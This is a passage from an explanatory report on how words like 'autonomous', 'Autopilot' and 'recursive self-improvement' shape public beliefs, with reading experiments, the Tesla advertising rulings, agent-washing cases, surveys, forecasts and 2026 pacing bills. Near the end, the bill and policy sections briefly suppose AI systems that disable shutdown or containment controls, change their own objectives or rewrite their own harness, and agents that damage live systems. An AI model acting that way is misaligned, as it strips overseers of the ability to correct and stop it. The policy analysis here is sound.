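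Pauketat and colleagues also give a pooled *d* of 0.72 for autonomy. This figure averages all the outcomes, including whether readers noticed that Corion was autonomous, so it greatly overstates the effect on perceived threat.

Support for bans on advanced AI didn't change significantly in any of the three experiments, although people who saw AI as more harmful tended to support bans. The policy questions may not have fit the story well. One asked about a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, which has little to do with an assistant that turns itself on. Readers might have responded differently to a rule requiring human approval before an AI agent takes certain actions.

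The last column shows how much readers infer when a text leaves something out. In the first experiment, the description of Corion's autonomy didn't mention feelings, but people who read that it was autonomous thought it far more capable of having them. In the other two, the text also stated whether Corion could feel, and the effect of autonomy on this judgment fell by about four-fifths. Stating plainly what a system lacks can apparently prevent much of the misunderstanding.

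Readers also inferred autonomy from feelings. In the remaining experiment, the text described only whether Corion could feel. Readers thought the version with feelings was much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64) and, after reading about it, saw AI as somewhat more harmful (*d* = 0.32). The effect on harm disappeared in the later experiments, which specified autonomy separately. This suggests that people had found the Corion with feelings threatening mainly because they assumed it was autonomous, though Pauketat and colleagues think changes in news coverage after ChatGPT's launch could also have contributed.

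### Why the results differ

The two studies got different results partly because they changed different things. Hou and colleagues, who found that human-like language barely affected opinions, changed the verbs and kept the facts as similar as they could. Pauketat and colleagues found that a description of autonomy made AI seem more threatening, but their descriptions differed in the facts, since an assistant that can turn itself on is different from one that can't. People who are told that an AI is more independent have a reason to think it more dangerous, whatever words the text uses.

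The third experiment in the table supports this explanation. Pauketat and colleagues removed the explicit labels for autonomy and sentience and left only the descriptions of what Corion could do. Perceived harm still rose, so the effect doesn't depend on the labels. The increase was about half as large as before, but the experiment also had new participants, so it isn't clear that removing the labels caused the drop.

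The sizes of the effects are also compatible. Hou and colleagues had about 360 readers for each style of wording, which by a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.21. Their experiment could easily miss an effect as small as the 0.11 that Pauketat and colleagues found in their largest experiment. The result is therefore good evidence against a moderate or large effect of human-like verbs, but not against a very small one.

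We should expect wording to affect whom readers credit or blame for a particular event more than it affects their general attitudes toward AI, although nobody has compared the two in a single experiment. A reader learns about Dr. A.I. from a single paragraph, so the paragraph's grammar is a large part of the evidence about who did what. That reader already has years of other information about whether AI is good for society, and a few verbs add little to it.

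In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) make a similar distinction between experiments that change individual words and those that change the underlying concept. They note that earlier reviews had mostly covered the first type. Replacing "think" with "calculate" in an article changes a word, while presenting AI research as a chain reaction instead of an industry changes the concept. None of these AI experiments tested a conceptual change like that.

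"AI builds itself" is partly a choice of verb and partly a factual claim. A reader who takes it literally will falsely believe that people are no longer needed. This makes the phrase closer to the description of the autonomous Corion than to a sentence in which a model "thinks", so the null result for human-like verbs is weak evidence that the phrase is harmless.

### What one reading can show

In all these experiments, people read about AI once and answered questions soon afterwards. Most were students or paid volunteers from online panels, and many had to pass a test of whether they had read carefully. Someone who glances at a headline on a phone reads much less carefully, and people often ignore headlines altogether, which paid participants can't do.

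Participants had also encountered human-like descriptions of AI for years before taking part. Seven pages of plain prose can't undo that, so the experiments measure the effect of slightly more or less of such language, not the effect of years of exposure. If most of the effect came from early exposure, an experiment in 2026 would find almost nothing, even though the language had once mattered a good deal.

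Very small effects could still have consequences. If opinions are normally distributed and the public is evenly divided, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations turns a 50–50 split into about 54–46. That could decide a close vote on regulation, provided the shift lasts and nobody is arguing the other way. The effects of repeated exposure might add up, or people might stop noticing the language. None of these experiments followed readers for long enough to find out.

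The texts may also have been milder than the language critics worry about. Hou and colleagues deliberately chose neutral explanatory articles, which are very different from headlines about an intelligence explosion. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of research on political metaphor, found that scholars who criticise metaphors in real texts tend to study more negative and extreme examples than experimenters do.

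### The phrases nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to test how readers understand "recursive self-improvement" or "AI builds itself". Experiments on the names of car features come closer to testing a specific promise of autonomy, but they concern a different technology. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, only two of whom clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. Without a comparison group that heard different wording, interviews can't show whether the phrase "recursive self-improvement" influenced the answers.

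The AI experiments also did not measure how much human work readers think lies behind a real system, which is the most important question for these phrases. Someone can wrongly believe that Claude designs its successors alone and still give an average answer about whether AI is good for society, so asking only for opinions would miss the mistake.

A simple experiment could test whether wording changes what people believe. Researchers would give three groups the same article about Anthropic under different headlines: "AI builds itself", "AI writes most of the code for its successors", or "AI is a tool for engineers". They would then ask readers who chooses the research goals, who approves a new model, and how soon AI might do the whole job without people. The third headline would test whether modest wording leads readers to underestimate what AI does. Some people should see only the headline,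 and the researchers should repeat the questions a few weeks later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two headlines, they would need about 1,600 readers for each headline.

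## Product names that promise autonomy

Tesla has sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A driver who takes such a name literally may stop watching the road and crash. Car engineers have a shared standard for describing automation, so a product's name can be compared with what the product does and what people expect it to do.

### What the SAE levels measure

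The standard, J3016, comes from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, which first issued it in 2014. It divides driving automation into six levels. The table follows the summary in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund.)

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
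|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stands by to take over if the system asks or fails |
| 4 | Does all the driving, but only in certain places or conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
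| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

The most important boundary lies between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate for an hour without the driver touching anything, but the driver still has to notice whatever the system misses. SAE tells drivers in a chart printed in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". At level 3 the system monitors the road, and the person only has to be ready to take over when prompted.

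A level therefore describes how the system and the person divide the work, and is a poor measure of how well the car drives. Suppose a level 2 system needs the driver to step in once every 3,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to do so about four times a year, at unpredictable moments, after thousands of miles in which watching the road made no difference. A better level 2 system would need help less often, which would make it easier to mistake for level 3.

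J3016 avoids the words "autonomous" and "self-driving". CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that people use both words for systems with very different abilities. SAE also prefers to call the driving task automated rather than the vehicle, because a car's automated feature can be switched off. Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means* adds that "autonomous", in legal terms, describes a system that sets its own rules, whereas a car should obey the rules of the road. That legal meaning is close to the philosophical sense of autonomy.

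### What drivers think "Autopilot" permits

The best evidence on names comes from a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, reported in *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020). The survey covered the names of five level 2 systems then on sale. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random, so roughly 800 people judged each one. Drivers were not told the brand or what the system did.

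Forty-eight percent of drivers said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's Autopilot. InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. No other name scored above 33%. Drivers were also more likely to think that Autopilot made it safe to look at scenery, read a book, text or talk on a phone. Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. With 800 people per name, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, so it is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap on hands-free driving.

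Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet far fewer people thought hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise than with Autopilot. On this question, the names led drivers to overestimate Autopilot and underestimate Super Cruise.

Because Teoh assigned the names at random, the differences must come from the names, but some drivers probably recognised Autopilot as Tesla's and answered from what they had read about the company. The same word on an unknown car might have a weaker effect. The survey also measured beliefs rather than driving. Few respondents had driven a car with a level 2 system, and owners see warnings and a manual that respondents to a telephone survey don't.

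Better names would not clear up all the confusion. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos of the dashboard display in a Mercedes with a level 2 system. Most struggled to understand what was happening when a car ahead was too far away for the system to detect, and a short training session did not solve the problem.

Some flattering words seem to have little effect on drivers' expectations. One is "trustworthy", which some philosophers object to using for machines because trusting someone normally involves expecting goodwill, which machines lack. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then asked about three driving scenarios. On a five-point scale, the "trustworthy" group rated the AI's accountability at 3.47 and its blame at 3.50, compared with 3.53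 and 3.52 in the "reliable" group. Neither difference was statistically significant. The label also made no significant difference to people's confidence in driving with the AI or learning to use it.

Participants also rated eight statements about accepting the technology, and the "trustworthy" group agreed more with two of them: that automotive AI would be easy to learn (p = 0.048) and that it cares about people's well-being (p = 0.003). A strict correction for eight tests requires a p-value below about 0.006, so only the well-being result remains significant. As Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge, that result may reflect the wording of the guidelines, which said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms". The experiment also had no group without a label, so it can't rule out that both words raised people's opinion of the AI equally.

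"Autopilot" implies a factual claim, that the driver can do less, while "trustworthy" is praise that implies nothing about what the driver has to do. This fits the earlier experiments, in which describing an AI as able to act independently changed people's views more than using human-like verbs did.

### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) sets out the allegation that, from May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV said that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles at the time and still could not in December 2025.

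Tesla had long defended the name "Autopilot" as a reference to aircraft, where an autopilot does much of the flying but the plane still needs a pilot. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that Tesla also argued that "no reasonable person" would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, and that the sentence about trips described what the company intended for the future. (Electrek covers electric cars and is openly critical of Tesla, but it quotes the ruling at length.) The aircraft comparison is accurate, but Teoh's survey suggests that it doesn't help much, since nearly half of drivers thought Autopilot made it safe to let go of the wheel.

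An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla, and the DMV adopted the findings that December. The judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She did not consider "Autopilot" plainly false, but said it followed an unlawful tradition of using ambiguity to mislead customers while "maintaining some level of deniability about the intended meaning".

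This closely fits the definition of strategic polysemy. According to the judge, Tesla's advertising drew on the everyday idea of a car that drives itself, but the company's defence relied on the narrower meaning that pilots give to "autopilot". LaCroix and colleagues did not document a similar retreat to a narrow meaning for "agent".

The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided any suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

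Tesla also sued the DMV that month to overturn the finding. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, Tesla argued that the DMV never proved that the names had confused anyone about whether the cars needed a driver. The judge had written that the DMV could regulate advertising without showing that an advertisement had deceived a particular person. However, Electrek reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Electrek doesn't give the questions or the sample size, so the exact share is uncertain, but Tesla had little reason to commission a poll that exaggerated the problem.

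Buyers who sued Tesla themselves have had more trouble proving their case. They say the company misrepresented its cars' hardware as good enough for full self-driving. A federal judge let thousands of Californians sue together, reasoning that they had probably seen this claim on Tesla's website. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that an appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026 because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen it. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Researchers running an experiment know who read which claim, but even a court with access to a company's records may be unable to find that out about its customers.

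Tesla now uses different names for the product in Europe and the United States. In October 2026 it began calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while seeking approval from more European regulators, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany had called the old name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. When Dutch regulators approved the system in April, they stated that a car using it "is not self-driving". American customers still buy "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", where "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving". Teoh's survey was too early to test whether buyers understand the added word as a correction.

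The American name may become more accurate. Tesla hopes to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). A car that drives unsupervised inside a zone but needs a driver outside it would reach level 4 at most, so "full" would still be an overstatement.

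### Why crash data cannot isolate a name

IIHS describes fatal Tesla crashes in 2016, 2018 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the car did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after linking "Full Self-Driving" to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These records can't show what effect the product names had.

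One reason is that each name comes with a particular car, a particular system and a particular group of buyers. Suppose two systems each have 2 crashes per 100 million miles on motorways and 10 in cities. If half the miles driven with the bolder-named system are in cities, but only a tenth of those driven with the other are, their overall rates will be 6 and 2.8. The system with the bolder name would seem more than twice as dangerous even if its name had no effect on anyone. A difference in where owners drive could also hide a real effect of the name.

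Crash records also don't show what the driver believed. Someone might let go of the wheel because of the word "Autopilot", because the car has handled the same bend fifty times, or because they are tired. Public records often lack detail even about the car. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed a man, in which Tesla's partly redacted data confirmed that driver assistance was on.

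Comparing crashes before and after a name change wouldn't isolate the effect of the name, even though the cars stay much the same, because Tesla changed other things too. When it dropped the name "Autopilot" in the United States and Canada, it also stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product. The version of "Full Self-Driving" that Dutch regulators approved is more restrictive than the American one, so a lower crash rate under the name "Assisted Driving" could come from the restrictions. A clean test would give new drivers the same car and software under randomly chosen names and record where they looked. Researchers could do this safely in a driving simulator.

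### "Agents" and hidden workers

A software company that calls its product an "agent" doesn't have to meet any standard like J3016. Critics use the term "AI washing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for exaggerating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner defined the narrower term "agent washing" as rebranding existing chatbots, assistants and automation software as agents without giving them substantial new abilities. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did.

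This estimate depends on how much ability counts as "substantial". A fairly basic chatbot that can search the web may count as an agent in the narrow technical sense, and many of the products Gartner dismissed may too. Their buyers could still feel misled if they had expected software that would finish a job unattended. The estimate is also dated, because the models that companies can now use in agents are far more capable.

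US authorities have acted where the facts were less open to interpretation. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, settled a case against Presto Automation. Presto sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders, and had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take them. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human intervention. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC did not fine the company.

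In a more extreme case that April, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million for the app, which was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website. Prosecutors alleged that it automated effectively none of them, and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre were completing purchases by hand.

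The deception lay in concealing the human involvement. A level 2 car also depends on a person, but the driver has a chance of learning that they are that person. Restaurants and investors had no such chance if nobody had told them about the workers in a call centre. These cases were easier to bring than a case about the word "agent" would be, because investigators can count how many orders needed help and compare the count with a claim that none did. There is no agreed number of unaided steps that makes a chatbot an agent.

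### When the label is accurate

Some agents now do what sellers promise. The Claude agents in Anthropic's safety experiment, for example, worked unattended. A buyer who concluded from the Nate case that every agent has a call centre behind it would be wrong about them.

Readers still can't tell from the label how often an agent succeeds. OpenAI's agent failed about half the time on research tasks of a few hours. An agent with that failure rate can be very useful because a programmer can reject bad code the next morning, though nobody would ride in a driverless car that failed as often. A driver has to catch a car's mistakes as they happen, which is why level 2 requires constant attention.

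This advantage disappears when an agent acts on a live system. An agent that sends payments, deletes files or enters another company's servers may do damage before anyone reads its output. A model that can safely run unattended in a sealed test environment may need close supervision on a working system, so "autonomous" means little unless the conditions are stated. J3016 includes them in its definition of level 4, but a product name usually leaves them out.

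Modest names can lead people to underestimate a product's autonomy, as "Super Cruise" did. The name of GitHub's coding software, Copilot, implies that a human is at the controls. Since 2025 the product has included an agent that works on assigned tasks in the background and submits the finished code for review. A manager who took the name literally might assume that someone was watching the agent work.

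## Public expectations in surveys, and the terms in law and policy

A product name mostly affects what people believe a system does now. The phrase "AI builds itself" also implies a prediction, so it could change what people expect AI to do in the coming years. Surveys record those expectations, and in 2026 American lawmakers began using the language of self-improvement in bills.

### What the public and AI staff expect

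In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. The table combines the main findings of *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) with figures from a Korean summary of the full report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| Measure | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
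| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth figures by entering each person's survey answers into Anthropic's own economic model, so respondents did not predict growth directly. Beliefs about how much time AI saves explained more of the gap than anything else.

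The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, which is some evidence that hype has not given the public an inflated picture of present systems. But this agreement does little to show whether people mistakenly think AI already designs its own successors, as the phrase "AI builds itself" suggests.

Anthropic's staff probably hear more talk of self-improvement than almost anyone, and they expect far more from AI than the public does. The talk may have raised their expectations, but there are other possible explanations. They chose to work at an AI company, many stand to gain if it succeeds, and they use its newest models every day. Some may also talk about self-improvement because they already expected it.

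A gap this large could arise even if language had no effect on expectations. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of people who work closely with the best models expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 35% of everyone else. If everyone at a company works closely with those models, 90% of its staff will expect the discovery. If only 7% of the country's adults work closely with them, the national figure will be 39%.

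Sacher and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to have had different experiences of AI but to share a view of how automation affects jobs. This doesn't rule out an effect of language, but surveying each group only once can't separate that effect from other influences.

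### Polls about concern and control

Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public directly about self-improving AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. In late June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier, 50% were more concerned than excited, and the 2-point difference could easily be chance.

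The 2026 poll took place a few weeks after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, so the publicity around the essay did not cause a large, immediate jump in general concern. Because the poll asked about daily life, it could still have missed a change in how people feel about AI research.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI in November and December 2025. The most common fears were job loss (64%) and dependence on AI for thinking (56%). According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, respondents chose from a list of 20 possible harms. They worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism much more often than about AI running out of control by itself.

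This seems to conflict with Pew's research. The summary of Wiblin's podcast interview with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, lists the belief that AI is "fundamentally uncontrollable" among the main causes of public anxiety. But "uncontrollable" has at least two meanings. Someone may think that governments can't keep up with AI companies, or that the machines will disobey the people running them. Only the second resembles the stories about rogue AI, so pollsters have to specify which one they mean.

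### What forecasters expect

People who know the field's vocabulary well still disagree widely about its future. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the answers about AGI from April and May 2026. In the survey question, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

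The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. A headline can easily omit this condition and make it seem that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. The experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 40%, which is half of 80%.

Six months later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project predicted a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this roughly as the point where a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones. They moved their forecast dates earlier after METR estimated that the speed of Anthropic's progress had doubled.

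The two forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because one covers all office work and the other covers only AI research. The later forecast's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", makes a further claim. A superhuman AI researcher would complete the automation of AI research, but that alone would not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

In late 2025, LEAP asked a set of questions designed around the idea that AI-driven research could cause "an explosion of AI capabilities", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The questions covered indirect signs, such as hiring, data centres and scores on a hard programming test. The median expert expected the best score on that test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored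 33% on one set of the test's problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

The experts' forecasts for 2026 also looked cautious within weeks. They expected the best model at the end of the year to complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% success. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

Members of the public expected slower progress, with a median date of 2037 for 80% success on eight-hour tasks, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. We would expect the opposite order if dramatic language had made the public wildly overconfident about AI, though people might have given an even later date without such language.

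The wording of a question can also mislead the people who report the answers. LEAP asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would eventually judge that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be moderate, but thinks a fifth of the panel will call it rapid, should answer 20% for "rapid", which is not the same as giving rapid progress a 20% chance. Readers made this criticism of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised the report.

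People can answer a question about a concrete event without agreeing on what "rogue" or "autonomous" means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put it at 70%.

### The words in legal texts

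The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Its preamble explains this as some independence from human involvement, which is the engineering sense of the word. The term only has to help separate AI from ordinary software, and the Act sets no minimum level, so both a chatbot and an agent that works alone for a week can qualify. This looseness does little harm because the Act's stricter duties depend on other things, such as what people use the system for.

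The definition also says that a system "may" adapt after deployment, so the Act covers models whose weights stay frozen.

A ban needs a much more precise definition of what it covers. In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a federal Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to a summary reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

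The scope of the ban depends on how it defines RSI. If RSI includes any AI that helps with AI research, as Genewein and colleagues use the term, the ban would cover daily work at every leading AI company. It would cover nothing that exists today if RSI means an AI designing its successor with no human help, and a company could stay within the law by having one person approve each step, however little that person understood. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a policy analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson addresses the problem of separating routine AI development from "true" RSI.

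Khanna's bill would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Investigators could use computer records to show that an agent had disabled a shutdown control. A change in objectives would be much harder to prove, because nobody can simply read a model's objectives from its weights.

Two California bills introduced on 7 December 2026 take different approaches. AB 1 would amend the state's existing law on advanced AI, which defines catastrophic risk mainly by deaths, injuries and financial damage. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill adds recursive self-improvement (RSI) to the catastrophic risks and defines the term. This treats a process as a danger in itself, before its results are known. Companies have to assess and report the risk in advance, so the definition will work only if they can recognise RSI as it approaches.

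SB 27 mostly regulates activities that a company can measure. Its first main rule limits the share of a large developer's computing power that can go into advanced AI research. Its second would bar the developer from using a model to automate research on advanced AI until some time after the model's weights last changed. During that delay, the developer could still train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank for now.

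Applying either rule does not require deciding whether a model is "improving itself", though someone still has to decide what counts as research. The delay also reflects a choice about which kinds of self-improvement matter. It starts again when the weights change, so an agent that rewrote its own harness after the delay had passed would not trigger a new one.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but list several gaps in it. Both rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Because training methods keep getting more efficient, a new model below that limit may outperform the older, larger models that a company would otherwise have to use. A startup could also buy access to a new model, do the research without waiting, and pass the results back. The bill has these gaps even though it avoids metaphor, so plain wording is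 not enough to make a rule effective.

The bill would require large developers to publish regular reports, including surveys of staff on how much AI helps them. METR found this kind of evidence weak when Anthropic relied on it.

#### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Company safety policies also attach duties to these terms. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration works only if someone can measure the speed-up and tell whether AI caused it. METR's range of estimates runs from well below that threshold to well above it.

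OpenAI's April 2025 framework equates RSI with fully automated AI research. One possible sign of this is an agent better than human research scientists. The other is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Because the second sign concerns speed, a company could reach it with people still doing important work. It also requires a fivefold speed-up, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling.

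### The argument over pace

Anthropic tried to introduce policymakers to the term "recursive self-improvement" early. When the company published its June essay, Jack Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that he wanted lawmakers informed before they started hearing about it "in earnest". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark described the milestone as telling an AI to "make a better version of yourself" and having it do so without help. He described an intelligence explosion as AI systems suddenly starting to improve at blinding speed.

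Anthropic also proposed a "fire drill" to test how company leaders, boards and governments would make decisions during such an explosion. Axios called the announcement "a positioning play" that strengthened Anthropic's reputation for responsibility. That may be true, but a drill could still reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to stop a training run.

Lawmakers had no settled definition of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to learn. In September, *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press explainer in Fortune, noted that some companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others require full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of RSI had been going on for years, since people already used old models to write code for new ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads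 the Future of Life Institute, used the term for AI that designs version after version, and said pursuing it was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Thickstun sounds relaxed and Aguirre alarmed partly because they use the term for different things.

Calls for a slowdown also changed between June and July. In June, Anthropic wanted AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Automated development can speed up gradually, so this wording does not require anyone to identify when RSI begins.

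Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also dropped June's condition. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down immediately so that work on preventing risks could catch up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The word "full" leaves room for AI to go on helping people build better models. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

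Anthropic CEO Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on AI, a waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve future ones. He recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period sets a minimum length for each cycle of improvement, which by Ord's proof is enough to prevent a mathematical singularity. Growth can still be very fast. The table uses the earlier example, in which the first gain is 10 units and each later gain is *k* times the last, and assumes that only the wait takes time.

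| Waiting period | Most cycles in a year | Gain, *k* = 0.8 | Gain, *k* = 1 | Gain, *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | about 50 | 260 | about 1,092 |
| 60 days | 6 | about 37 | 60 | about 77 |
| 90 days | 4 | about 30 | 40 | about 46 |

Training takes months, so a 14-day wait adds little to the cycle today. It would matter more if AI shortened the rest of the cycle. Older models can also continue the research during the wait, so even a long delay would not stop progress altogether.

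Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He compares the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks in total.

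Anthropic has promised not to apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during the wait. This promise is difficult to interpret because it depends on the purpose of the work, and one piece of work can have several purposes. For example, a model that repairs faulty training software during a security review also makes it easier to train the next model.

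#### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics object to who is proposing the rules. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. A rule that slows every company equally tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and Anthropic was one of them.

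Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, shares some of this suspicion but does not want the industry left alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting AI companies police themselves, particularly one that was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares.

Details of the proposals weaken the simplest form of the charge. SB 27's main limits apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, so smaller competitors could keep working at full speed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted comfortable rules would more likely ask for a weak federal law that overrode the states.

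Neither Sacks's charge nor Karpf's objection depends on what "self-improvement" means, and a company can gain from warning about a danger that is real.

### Responsibility and the cost of waiting

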